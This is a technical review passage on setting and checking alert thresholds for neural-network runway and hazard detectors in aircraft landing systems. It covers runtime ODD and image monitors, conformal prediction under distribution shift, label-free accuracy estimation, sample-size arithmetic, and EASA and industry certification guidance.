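Roberts and colleagues propose measuring how much sensitivity (the share of hazards that raise an alert) and specificity (the share of harmless images that don't) change between datasets at the same threshold. They square the distance between the two pairs of rates and sum it over all thresholds. This detects shifts that the ranking measure misses, but it is not well suited to rare hazards. When all scores rise by 1 in the example, sensitivity at the threshold goes from 0.841 to 0.977 and specificity from 0.999 to 0.977. The squared distance is 0.019, and the extra false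 alerts contribute only about 2% of it. For an aircraft system, comparing the false-alarm rates as a ratio would be more useful.

Uncertainty can also rank errors less reliably when conditions change. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tests whether a network that labels individual pixels is more uncertain about the ones it gets wrong. On clean images, its uncertainty was higher for a wrong pixel than for a correct one 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell to 64.8% with mild noise and blur and 65.5% with strong noise and blur. Label quality fell much further, from 0.764 to 0.186, where 1 means perfect overlap with the true labels. The uncertainty was still somewhat informative, but with most pixels wrong, it could not efficiently identify the correct ones.

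Calibration matters more directly when other software treats the score as a probability. One of the trackers in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* divides the confidence $c$ of each runway detection by $1-c$ to estimate the odds that the object exists. A confidence of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1, which would become 729 to 1 if the software multiplied them over three frames. But if detections with this score are right only 70% of the time, the odds should be 2.3 to 1 per frame and about 13 to 1 over three frames. Both results assume that the frames are independent and that the object was as likely to exist as not beforehand. The combined odds could then cross a fixed threshold on weaker evidence than intended, even if the detector ranked single frames well.

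Error rates can change even when the network stays calibrated. Suppose fog hides vehicles as in the last row of the hazard table, and the network adjusts its probabilities perfectly. Alerting above 5.2% still minimizes expected loss on each frame, but the system now misses 43% of vehicles instead of 16%. An uncalibrated system with the old threshold would miss 50%, and its false-alarm rate would stay at its design value of 0.13%. Both systems would fail a safety requirement that limits the share of missed vehicles.

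## Checking in flight whether a threshold still holds

During a flight, a camera system rarely receives confirmation that an alert was right. It can instead compare its images and flight conditions with those used in development, estimate its own error rate, or check its output against another source of position. Some methods also change the threshold in flight. All of these approaches depend on information that may be missing or wrong when conditions change.

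### Comparing images and flight conditions with development

The simplest check is whether the aircraft is flying within the operational design domain (ODD). Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such a check in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, using a drone in place of an air taxi. A small YOLO detector looked for people on the landing pad, represented by mannequins. The ODD monitor took position, speed and attitude from the flight sensors. It accepted an image only if the drone was 20 to 50 metres above the ground, flew no faster than 10 metres per second, tilted its camera by at most 10 degrees and stayed inside a permitted area. When the monitor rejected an image, a warning light came on. A counter showed the pilot how many images it had rejected in the last 30 seconds.

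The researchers labelled 587 images from twelve flights. Across all the images, 74% of the detector's boxes were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. Within the ODD, the figures were 96% and 87%. The improvement is large partly because several flights deliberately broke the ODD's limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so an aircraft that rarely leaves its ODD would gain less.

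A second monitor looked at the images themselves. It calculated four properties, each between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value divided by its maximum of 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255.
- Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ divided by its maximum of 8, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$. Low contrast gives low entropy.
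- Edge content is the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels.

For each property, the researchers fit a curve to the values in the training images and choose a cut-off beyond which there are too few of these images to trust the detector. They also use the Mahalanobis distance, which finds unusual combinations. If two properties lie $a$ and $b$ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of $\rho$, the distance $d$ is given by

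$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose brightness and edge count have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.6. A hazy image that is equally bright but has an edge count 1.5 standard deviations below average has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual alone.

For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The planned altitude, speed and camera angle were all within the ODD, so the flight sensors detected no fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy also looked normal. Only edge content revealed the tape, as it was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it.

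The other three properties depend on which pixel values occur, not where they occur, which helps explain why they missed a blur. Edge content will not catch every blur either, since a similar monitor built by Dario and colleagues let through most runway images with medium frosted blur.

### Unusual images and misread images

A network can classify an unusual image correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps. A 34-layer ResNet correctly classified 93.7% of the originals, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It is hard to say at which step the images become out-of-distribution (OOD).

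Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 images brightened by a factor of 2, and rejects exactly the brightened ones. The network makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened images, so the monitor catches 76% of the errors. But the network read 804 of the 1,000 rejected images correctly.

Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect monitors of this kind on 27 datasets with two networks each. Even when the OOD images showed unfamiliar objects, so that every prediction on them was wrong, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The monitors missed more errors when the OOD images showed familiar objects with changed brightness, blur or resolution. The researchers conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to select thresholds for such monitors, uses the same standard.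 The monitor's own threshold can also become unsuitable, because it usually comes from development data.

Some monitors examine the network's internal state instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal representation of an image contains the features that its position estimate relies on, and discarding the estimate if they are absent. The check is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident output without the evidence to support it. It would probably not catch a taxiway whose markings produce the same features as a runway's.

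In *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025) trained a small network that uses several confidence measures to classify each of a drone's detections as a known object, an unknown object or background. Training takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor. But it requires examples of unknown objects, and performance dropped significantly when these came from unrelated datasets.

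A monitor can assign an image a probability of being unknown instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz do this by adding "unknown" as an extra class. They relabel the 5% most uncertain validation images as unknown and fit a function that turns the uncertainty score into a logit for that class. A runway that the network recognises clearly can then keep a high probability even if the image is slightly unusual. But the relabelled images come from development data, so the fitted probabilities may not hold in fog.

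### A threshold from held-out errors

Conformal prediction uses a network's errors on held-out images to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose engineers measure how far the predicted position of a runway corner is from the true one on $n$ held-out images, and can tolerate a miss rate of $\alpha$. They sort the errors and pick the one in place

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

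where the brackets mean rounding up. This error, $q$, becomes the radius of a circle around every later prediction. If $r_{\text{new}}$ is the error on a new image and no two errors are equal, then

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(r_{\text{new}} \le q) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true corner lies inside the circle. The argument works for any network, but a less accurate one gets a larger circle.

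But the places are equally likely only if the held-out and new images are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Fog makes large errors more likely, so a new error will tend to take one of the last places and the true corner will fall outside the circle too often.

The same method can set a hazard alert. With 99 held-out frames that show a vehicle, a system that alerts at or above the tenth-lowest score would miss at most 10% of vehicles. If these scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier hazard example, the threshold will be about 0.72. If fog then lowers vehicle scores by 1, the system will miss 39% of vehicles.

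Very low miss rates require a lot of data. For a rate of 0.1%, the formula needs at least 999 frames that show a vehicle to give a finite threshold. Even that many would not be enough if they came from only a few approaches, because the frames would be too alike.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to two runway detectors. In their landing system, a second network looks for the runway's corners inside the detected box, so a box that cuts off a corner can spoil the position estimate. They enlarged each box so that it would contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. To do this, they calculated a separate margin for each of the four sides and allowed each side a miss rate of 0.3/4 = 7.5%. They used either a fixed number of pixels or a fixed share of the box's width and height:

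| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed pixels | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, share of box | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed pixels | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, share of box | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four exceed the target, partly because dividing the miss rate by four is conservative. Even if errors on the four sides were independent, the whole runway would be inside 73% of the time.

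The researchers also calculated average precision under a stricter rule, which counts a box only if it contains the entire runway. With fixed-pixel margins, the stricter score rose from 0.8% to 56.9% for YOLOv5, while ordinary average precision fell from 96.9% to 92.7%. So the original boxes overlapped the runways well but almost always cut off part of the runway.

A fixed margin works less well for distant runways. For YOLOv5 it adds 11.8 pixels on the left and 8.9 on the right, which would double the width of a 20-pixel box. A target of 70% is also far too low for landing. Raising it to 99.9% would require at least 3,999 calibration images, more than the 2,315 in the researchers' whole test set.

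Zouzou and colleagues apparently took their calibration and test images from the same collection, so the test does not show whether the guarantee holds in bad weather. They note that it depends on calibration data that match the conditions in use.

### Reweighting for a known change

If engineers know how the mix of images has changed, they can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each held-out error the weight

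$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of image } x \text{ in use}}{\text{probability of image } x \text{ in development}}$$

and choose the threshold so that errors up to it carry a share of $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. (The new image also gets a weight, and the calculation treats its unknown error as infinitely large.)

In a test on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, ordinary conformal ranges with a 90% target contained 90.2% of the true values when there was no shift. Coverage fell to 82.2% when the researchers changed the mix of test cases, and returned to 90.8% when they applied the correct weights.

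Weighting makes the data go less far. Suppose 950 held-out images are clear and 50 are hazy, but half the images in use are hazy. Each clear image gets a weight of 0.53 and each hazy one a weight of 10. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of images is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which gives 190 instead of 1,000. On an approach where every frame is hazy, only the 50 hazy images would count.

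The weights are easy to calculate here because haze is the only thing that changes. For whole images, engineers would need the ratio of two probabilities over millions of possible pixel patterns. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the method gives correct coverage only if engineers know this ratio exactly or approximate it well.

Reweighting also requires some development images of each condition, because a condition with no images has nothing to reweight. And it assumes that the correct answer for a given image has not changed. A bent camera bracket breaks this assumption, because a runway in the middle of the picture no longer means that the aircraft is pointing at it.

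### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without any knowledge of the shift. Their method starts with a miss rate $\alpha_1$, usually the target $\alpha$, and updates it after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true answer fell outside the stated range and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. After 11 misses in a row, $\alpha_t$ has dropped from 0.10 to about 0.05, and the next range is wider.

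The method needs no assumption about how the data change. After $T$ predictions, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma},$$

or $181/T$ with these numbers. From 3 to 0.08 nautical miles before the runway, an aircraft flying at 140 knots takes about 75 seconds, in which a camera with 20 frames a second records 1,500 frames. The guaranteed miss rate over such an approach is 22% at most. For the first 100 frames, the formula gives no useful limit at all.

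A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the ranges fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that, according to the original theory, the step size should match how much the best value of $\alpha_t$ varies over time, which engineers would have to know in advance. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so the system could miss very often in a patch of fog and offset those misses with overly wide ranges afterwards.

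Above all, the method needs the true answer soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès tested it on daily swings in share prices, which are known by the next day.

### Satellite and instrument-landing positions as true answers

An aircraft can sometimes use its other navigation equipment to check a network that locates the runway in camera images. A satellite receiver gives the aircraft's position and inertial sensors give its attitude. Software can combine these with the runway's surveyed coordinates to calculate where the runway corners should appear in the image, then compare the result with the network's output.

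These calculated corners have errors of their own. A sideways position error of $e$ metres at a distance of $d$ metres moves a corner by about $fe/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. An attitude error moves it by $f$ times the angle in radians, whatever the distance. For an invented camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels:

| Distance to the corner | Shift from a position error of 2 metres | Shift from an attitude error of 0.1 degrees |
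|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 0.7 pixels | 3.5 pixels |
| 0.08 nautical miles | 27 pixels | 3.5 pixels |

Such a reference is too coarse to verify a stated error of one pixel. But while the runway is far away, it could reveal that a replacement bracket has shifted the whole image by 20 pixels. The consistency test on the four corners cannot detect such a shift.

The instrument landing system, which Zouzou and colleagues list among today's landing aids, uses radio beams that show only how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and from the correct descent path. This can expose an error in direction or height, but software would need the aircraft's full position to calculate all the runway's corners.

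Both references are least available when a landing camera would be most useful, such as during satellite jamming or at an airport without an instrument landing system. An incorrect reference could also make the ranges too wide to be useful. If a false satellite signal moved the calculated position by 100 metres, the update rule would count every correct camera output as a miss and keep widening the ranges. The comparison is also less independent if the landing system already uses the satellite position, for instance to decide where in the image to look for the runway.

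Neither reference shows whether a vehicle is on the runway, so checking hazard alerts would require true answers from another source, such as the crew or ground radar. Without a steady supply of these answers, engineers could still record flights, have people label the images later, and use the labels to review the threshold between flights, though not during one.

### Estimating accuracy without true answers

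When the correct answers are unavailable, the system can try to estimate its accuracy from its own scores. Average confidence is the obvious estimate, but it is too high when the network becomes overconfident. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, where the shift comes from changing background echoes instead of fog.

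*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, which estimates a network's error rate by counting low-confidence images instead of averaging confidence. Engineers choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of held-out images with confidence below $t$ equals the network's error rate on those images. In use, the share of new images below $t$ is the estimated error rate. For example, if a network is wrong on 8% of held-out images, engineers set $t$ so that 8% of them fall below it. If 30% of later images fall below $t$, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

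In tests on artificial corruptions, newly collected photographs and unfamiliar subgroups of known classes, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method relies on confidence falling when errors increase. In the earlier example of low-confidence alerts, 8.5% of clear frames had wrong outputs and 10% had confidence below 0.7, so 0.7 roughly meets the condition for $t$. In fog, only 15% of frames were below 0.7, so the estimated accuracy would be 85%, about the same as the average confidence, while the true accuracy was 57%.

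Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every shift. The reason is that the same new images can be consistent with different true answers. Suppose a simple detector alerts whenever it finds a dark shape on the runway. In development, half the frames show a vehicle. Dark shapes appear in 90% of those frames and in 30% of the empty ones, where they are shadows or tyre marks, so the detector alerts on 60% of all frames. In service it alerts on only 36%. There are at least two possible explanations:

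| Situation | Frames with an alert | Alerts that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| In service, if dark shapes are rarer but mean the same | 36% | 75% | 83% |
| In service, if vehicles are rarer but look the same | 36% | 25% | 72% |

The unlabelled images are identical in the last two rows, so any method that gives the right accuracy for one must be wrong for the other, unless someone knows which kind of shift has occurred. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers in this field commonly assume that only the inputs change, as in the middle row.

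Zang and colleagues instead compare the probabilities a detector assigns to each class with how common the classes were in training, and treat a large difference as a sign of errors. On measured radar data, this worked better than average confidence and average thresholded confidence. But it seems unsuitable for rare hazards. If half the training frames show a vehicle and almost no frames in service do, a perfect detector would appear to be wrong about half the time.

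These estimates also need many varied images. During a single landing approach, a sudden drop in estimated accuracy may be informative, but a small change probably isn't. The methods seem more useful for comparing weeks of flights across an airline's fleet than for deciding whether to trust the next alert.

### A separate threshold for each condition

The system can measure the condition itself, instead of estimating accuracy, and switch to a threshold that engineers chose for that condition. The inputs could be the time of day, the calculated height of the sun or the reported visibility. He and Schumann built a similar system at NASA for a camera that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the runway's centreline. Torens and colleagues describe its monitor as using fixed limits on quantities such as time of day, image blur and dirt to detect degraded performance, then switching to a different network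 or a conventional controller.

Switching thresholds helps only if the system judges the condition correctly. In the hazard example, the best daytime threshold is 1. If all scores are higher by 1 at night, the best night threshold is 2. With the right threshold, the loss from errors is 4.3 per 1,000 frames by day and by night. Using the day threshold at night raises it to 23, mostly through false alerts. Using the night threshold by day raises it to 9.2, because the system misses half the vehicles.

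If half the frames come from each condition, the best single threshold is about 1.7, with an average cost of 6.2. Perfect switching lowers the average cost to 4.3, but every percentage point of misjudged frames adds about 0.12, so switching is worse than the single threshold once the system misjudges more than about 16% of frames.

The system can calculate the height of the sun from the time and its position, so it should rarely confuse day and night. Visibility is harder to determine because a weather report may be half an hour old and describes conditions at the airport rather than along the whole approach. If the system estimates visibility from the camera image instead, it could mistake a dirty lens for fog.

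Near a boundary, small changes in the measurement could also make the system switch back and forth between thresholds. Engineers can prevent this with two limits, for example by switching to the fog threshold when visibility drops below 3,000 metres and back only when it rises above 4,000.

Even perfect measurements may bring little benefit, as Taylor and colleagues found with separate weather thresholds on driving images.

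Mondrian conformal prediction can provide a guarantee for each condition by calculating a separate quantile for each group of images, but it needs labelled images from every group. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit on guarantees for each class. If the shift is unrestricted and there are no labels from the new conditions, no method can provide these guarantees without sometimes adding wrong classes to its answers.

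To allow for some misjudged conditions, engineers can group the calibration images by the weather that the report or sensor indicated at the time, instead of the true weather. The "clear" group then includes some foggy images with outdated reports, and engineers set its threshold with those images included. The guarantee holds as long as reports and sensors are wrong about as often in service as they were during development, and in the same kinds of weather.

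## Setting and justifying a threshold during development

A threshold in approved software normally stays the same until the manufacturer gets a change approved. Engineers therefore need evidence beforehand that it will work in every condition the operational design domain (ODD) allows. For a hazard alert, they must show how often the system misses a hazard and how often it gives a false alert. For a low-confidence alert, they must show how often the network is wrong without an alert and how often an alert occurs when the network's output is right.

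An average false-alert rate over all conditions is not enough to justify a threshold, because the rate in one condition can be much higher. Suppose the limit is one false alert in 1,000 approaches. If 95% of approaches take place in ordinary light, with a false-alert rate of 0.05%, and 5% take place in low sun, with a rate of 1%, the overall rate is just under 0.1%. The system meets the limit on average, but its rate in low sun is ten times the limit.

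### Dividing the ODD into conditions

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to list the parameters that define the ODD and the permitted range of each. For a camera, the parameters can include weather, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on another, so a system could require better visibility at night than by day.

To check whether a dataset is complete, EASA suggests splitting each parameter's range into intervals and counting the images for every combination of intervals. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Four parameters (sun height, visibility, runway surface and distance) with three intervals each make 81 combinations, and eight such parameters make 6,561.

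For performance tests, EASA asks for "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". If this means that every pair of intervals must appear in at least one test, nine well-chosen combinations of the four parameters are enough. But those nine include only a third of the combinations of any three parameters. They could miss glare that occurs only when a low sun, haze and a wet runway coincide, so engineers would have to add such cases.

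Engineers should set the boundaries between conditions where the scores change. If false alerts become common when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon, an interval from 0 to 30 degrees would hide most of the problem. If engineers choose a boundary after seeing the results, they should confirm it on new data, because some differences between conditions arise by chance.

No list of parameters fully describes an image. EASA concedes that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". Tests on unfamiliar places partly address this problem.

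### Holding out runways, seasons and cameras

If engineers split recorded frames at random, a test frame may have been taken a twentieth of a second after a training frame. The test then mostly measures how well the network has memorized that approach. EASA says the test data should be allocated independently and have "no common data point" with the training and validation data. Two consecutive frames are different data points, so a random split could satisfy the second requirement. Keeping all images of a runway on the same side of the split, as Dario and colleagues did, is much stricter. Engineers can also split the data by season, since the ground cover and the sun's path change, and by individual camera.

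The number of cameras matters more than the number of frames from each. If engineers test a threshold on five cameras that the network has never seen, and cameras vary at random, a sixth camera has a one in six chance of being worse than all five. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of cameras are no worse than the worst one tested, engineers need 29 cameras, however many frames each one supplies, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

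Engineers also need separate data for choosing the threshold and for testing it. EASA warns that reworking a network after seeing its test results may invalidate the test set, which would mean collecting a new one. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* about comparing several networks on the same test set. Trying ten thresholds on the test data and keeping the best one causes the same problem.

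The final test should use the version of the network that will fly. Developers often store the weights with fewer digits so that the network runs faster on aircraft hardware, and this can change the scores slightly. If scores move by up to 0.01, boxes that originally scored between 0.685 and 0.705 may end up on the other side of a 0.695 threshold. EASA asks developers to set tolerances for such differences and to repeat the performance test on the converted network.

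### How many trials a claim needs

EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a network may perform in use than in training. One theoretical limit on the difference in error rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $d$ measures the complexity of the type of network and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With a complexity of one million and 100 million training images, the limit is 23 percentage points, which is useless for a rare error. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large neural networks, and points to limits based on a large test set instead.

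The simplest of these starts from a test without any false alerts. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no false alerts in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials. A single false alert raises the number considerably:

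| False alerts seen | Upper bound after 3,000 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,750 |

A system's true false-alert rate must be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. At a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, a system has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a false alert. At 0.01%, it has a 74% chance of passing in one condition, but only a 7% chance of passing in all nine. Engineers would do better to plan larger tests that allow a few false alerts, and to fix the permitted number in advance.

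Developers also need to decide in advance what happens when a condition fails. If one failure is enough to reject the threshold, a 95% test in each condition is sufficient. If they instead remove the failed conditions from the ODD and keep the others, unsafe conditions can pass by chance and stay in the ODD. Out of 20 conditions whose true rate is exactly at the limit, one would pass on average.

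Engineers can use the same arithmetic to set the threshold. If they set it at the highest score from 3,000 independent approaches without a hazard, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of later such approaches in the same conditions will exceed it. This threshold may miss too many hazards, so they would have to test for that separately.

### Frames are not independent trials

With 1,500 frames per approach, as in the earlier example, two approaches would supply 3,000. But those frames show one or two runways in one or two kinds of weather. A common rule of thumb for the number of independent trials in $m$ frames is

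$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same approach. For 1,500 frames this gives:

| Correlation | Independent trials per approach | Approaches needed for 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 302 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1,501 |
| 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

If a test produces no false alerts, developers cannot estimate how correlated false alerts are across frames from the same approach, so the safe choice is to count each approach as one trial. A false-alert limit per approach is also more useful to a crew than a limit per frame, since a rate of 0.1% per frame could mean a false alert on every approach.

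Even approaches can be too similar to one another. If 3,000 of them lead to the same ten runways, they provide little evidence about how a detector will perform on an eleventh. Dario and colleagues' test images show 79 runways. Even if their detector had worked perfectly on all of them, the upper bound on the share of runways where it fails would have been 3.7%.

Rare conditions take the longest to record. Suppose an airline fits recording cameras to 100 aircraft that each land four times a day. It would collect 3,000 approaches in about eight days, but would need 750 days to collect that many for a condition that occurs on 1% of approaches. Data for nine such conditions could be collected in parallel, so the total time would depend on the rarest one.

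Missed hazards are even harder to measure because vehicles are almost never on the runway during a real approach. Engineers would have to place vehicles on a closed runway or insert them into recorded images. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 independent cases without a miss, and repeated passes over the same parked truck would not count as independent.

### One threshold or several

For each condition, a useful test report would give the number of independent approaches, both error rates with their upper bounds, and the difference between average confidence and accuracy for outputs near and above the threshold. The last figure matters most if other software uses the score as a probability. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within two percentage points requires roughly 860 independent outputs.

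The earlier hazard example, with average scores of 2 for vehicle frames and −2 for empty ones, shows how these results lead to a decision. At night all scores rise by 1, and in haze only the scores of vehicle frames fall by 1. Each cell gives the share of vehicles missed and the share of empty frames with a false alert:

| Threshold | Day: missed / false | Night: missed / false | Haze: missed / false |
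|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 0.13% / 15.9% | 15.9% / 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% / 0.13% | 2.3% / 2.3% | 50% / 0.13% |
| 2 | 50% / 0.003% | 15.9% / 0.13% | 84% / 0.003% |

Suppose the limits per frame are 16% for misses and 0.14% for false alerts. A threshold of 1 meets both limits by day and a threshold of 2 meets both at night, but no single threshold meets them in both conditions. Choosing a "conservative" threshold does not solve this, because each error is limited by allowing more of the other. With a threshold of 2, chosen to limit false alerts at night, the system would miss half the vehicles by day. With a threshold of 0, chosen to limit misses in haze, it would raise a false alert in 16% of empty frames at night.

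Separate thresholds for day and night would work here if the system can reliably distinguish the two. No threshold meets both limits in haze, so the engineers would need another solution, such as improving the network, adding another sensor or removing haze from the ODD. EASA describes a similar step in its safety assessment, in which developers look for regions of the ODD with high errors and then propose design changes or limits on use.

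Each extra threshold needs its own test data and evidence of how often the system picks the wrong threshold. A separate threshold for each camera model would be easier to defend than one for each kind of weather, since maintenance records show which camera is installed.

### What simulated fog can stand in for

Simulation lets engineers change one thing at a time. They can add fog to the same approach in small steps and find the visibility at which the alert rate starts to climb. They can also produce combinations of conditions that rarely occur or would be dangerous to fly in. EASA says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data as a complement, for instance at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope. It also asks for robustness tests on difficult cases within the ODD, and names fog and snow as examples for computer vision.

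The simulation has to reproduce the right physics. In even fog, the contrast of an object at distance $d$ falls to about

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-3d/V},$$

where $C_0$ is its contrast in clear air and $V$ is the visibility. If the visibility is 5 kilometres, a runway 3 nautical miles away keeps only 4% of its contrast, while at half a nautical mile it keeps 57%. A filter that adds the same haze to every pixel misses this change during the approach, and the difference between the near and far ends of the runway.

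Real fog also brings changes that a filter may leave out. The runway is often wet and its lights are on, drops may collect on the lens, and the camera adjusts its exposure. Artificial noise added to a finished image has a similar weakness, because a real sensor produces noise before the camera sharpens and compresses the picture.

For these reasons, simulated fog is good for finding weaknesses and comparing designs but poor for showing an absolute error rate. Suppose engineers have 100 real approaches in fog and 2,900 simulated ones, all without a false alert. The real approaches alone support an upper bound of 3% on the false-alert rate. To claim a bound of 0.1% from all 3,000, the engineers would have to show that real and simulated fog produce the same share of very high scores, and 100 real approaches contain too few such scores to check this. They can compare ordinary scores in the two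 sets, and if even the averages differ, the simulation is unsuitable for setting the threshold.

### What European and US authorities require

In the safety-assessment and learning-assurance chapters of its 2024 concept paper, EASA sets no calibration requirement for a network that raises alerts, and neither limits expected calibration error (ECE) nor asks developers to report it. EASA does call calibration important in the same chapters for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow physics simulations.

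The paper separates uncertainty by source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a lack of training images with a low sun, and developers are to reduce it through better data and training. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and developers are to minimise it where practical and assess its effect on the whole system. EASA adds that monitoring functions may use a network's own uncertainty estimates.

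One EASA clause comes close to requiring calibration indirectly. Where a safety assessment must be quantitative, EASA wants performance metrics to give "a conservative estimation of the probability" of each failure. If a developer treats a score of 0.99 as a 1% chance of error in the safety case, and the network is overconfident, that estimate will be too low. But a developer who measures alert and error rates directly could satisfy the clause with uncalibrated scores.

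The concept paper also states that EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts do not need the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, which aviation reserves for the most serious failures. A landing system would therefore probably need independent safeguards around its network, however well its threshold performs in tests.

Some of these ideas go back to two projects by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company. The first, in 2020, produced a development process for machine learning with separate steps for data management, training and verification. The second ran until May 2021 and used a camera system for detecting other aircraft. In its report, Cima and colleagues call a check that inputs match the development distribution "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". The report is research and explicitly creates no expectations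 about certification.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements and is meant to maintain the current level of safety. EASA's summary of the proposal mentions neither calibration nor alert thresholds. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the 2024 concept paper, so developers can reasonably use that paper as a guide until formal rules are in place. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

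EASA published the next version of the concept paper, "Proposed Issue 03", on 3 June 2026. Its announcement describes the paper's wider scope but mentions no calibration requirement. In September, after comments had closed, EASA still called both this version and NPA 2025-07 proposals. It also suggested questions for national authorities to ask, including how a developer detects data drift and falling performance after deployment.

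Research for EASA has concentrated on properties other than calibration. The Machine Learning Application Approval project, a two-year study by Airbus Protect and two partners, looked for practical ways to meet the concept paper's objectives. According to EASA, its three main subjects were how representative data are, how well performance carries over to new data, and how robust models and training are. All three affect calibration under distribution shift, but a network can do well on them and still be poorly calibrated.

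Industry is writing its own standard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing software standards are insufficient because they start from requirements, whereas machine learning developers start from data. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on the problem since 2019, and its draft is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. In its annual report for 2025, published that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

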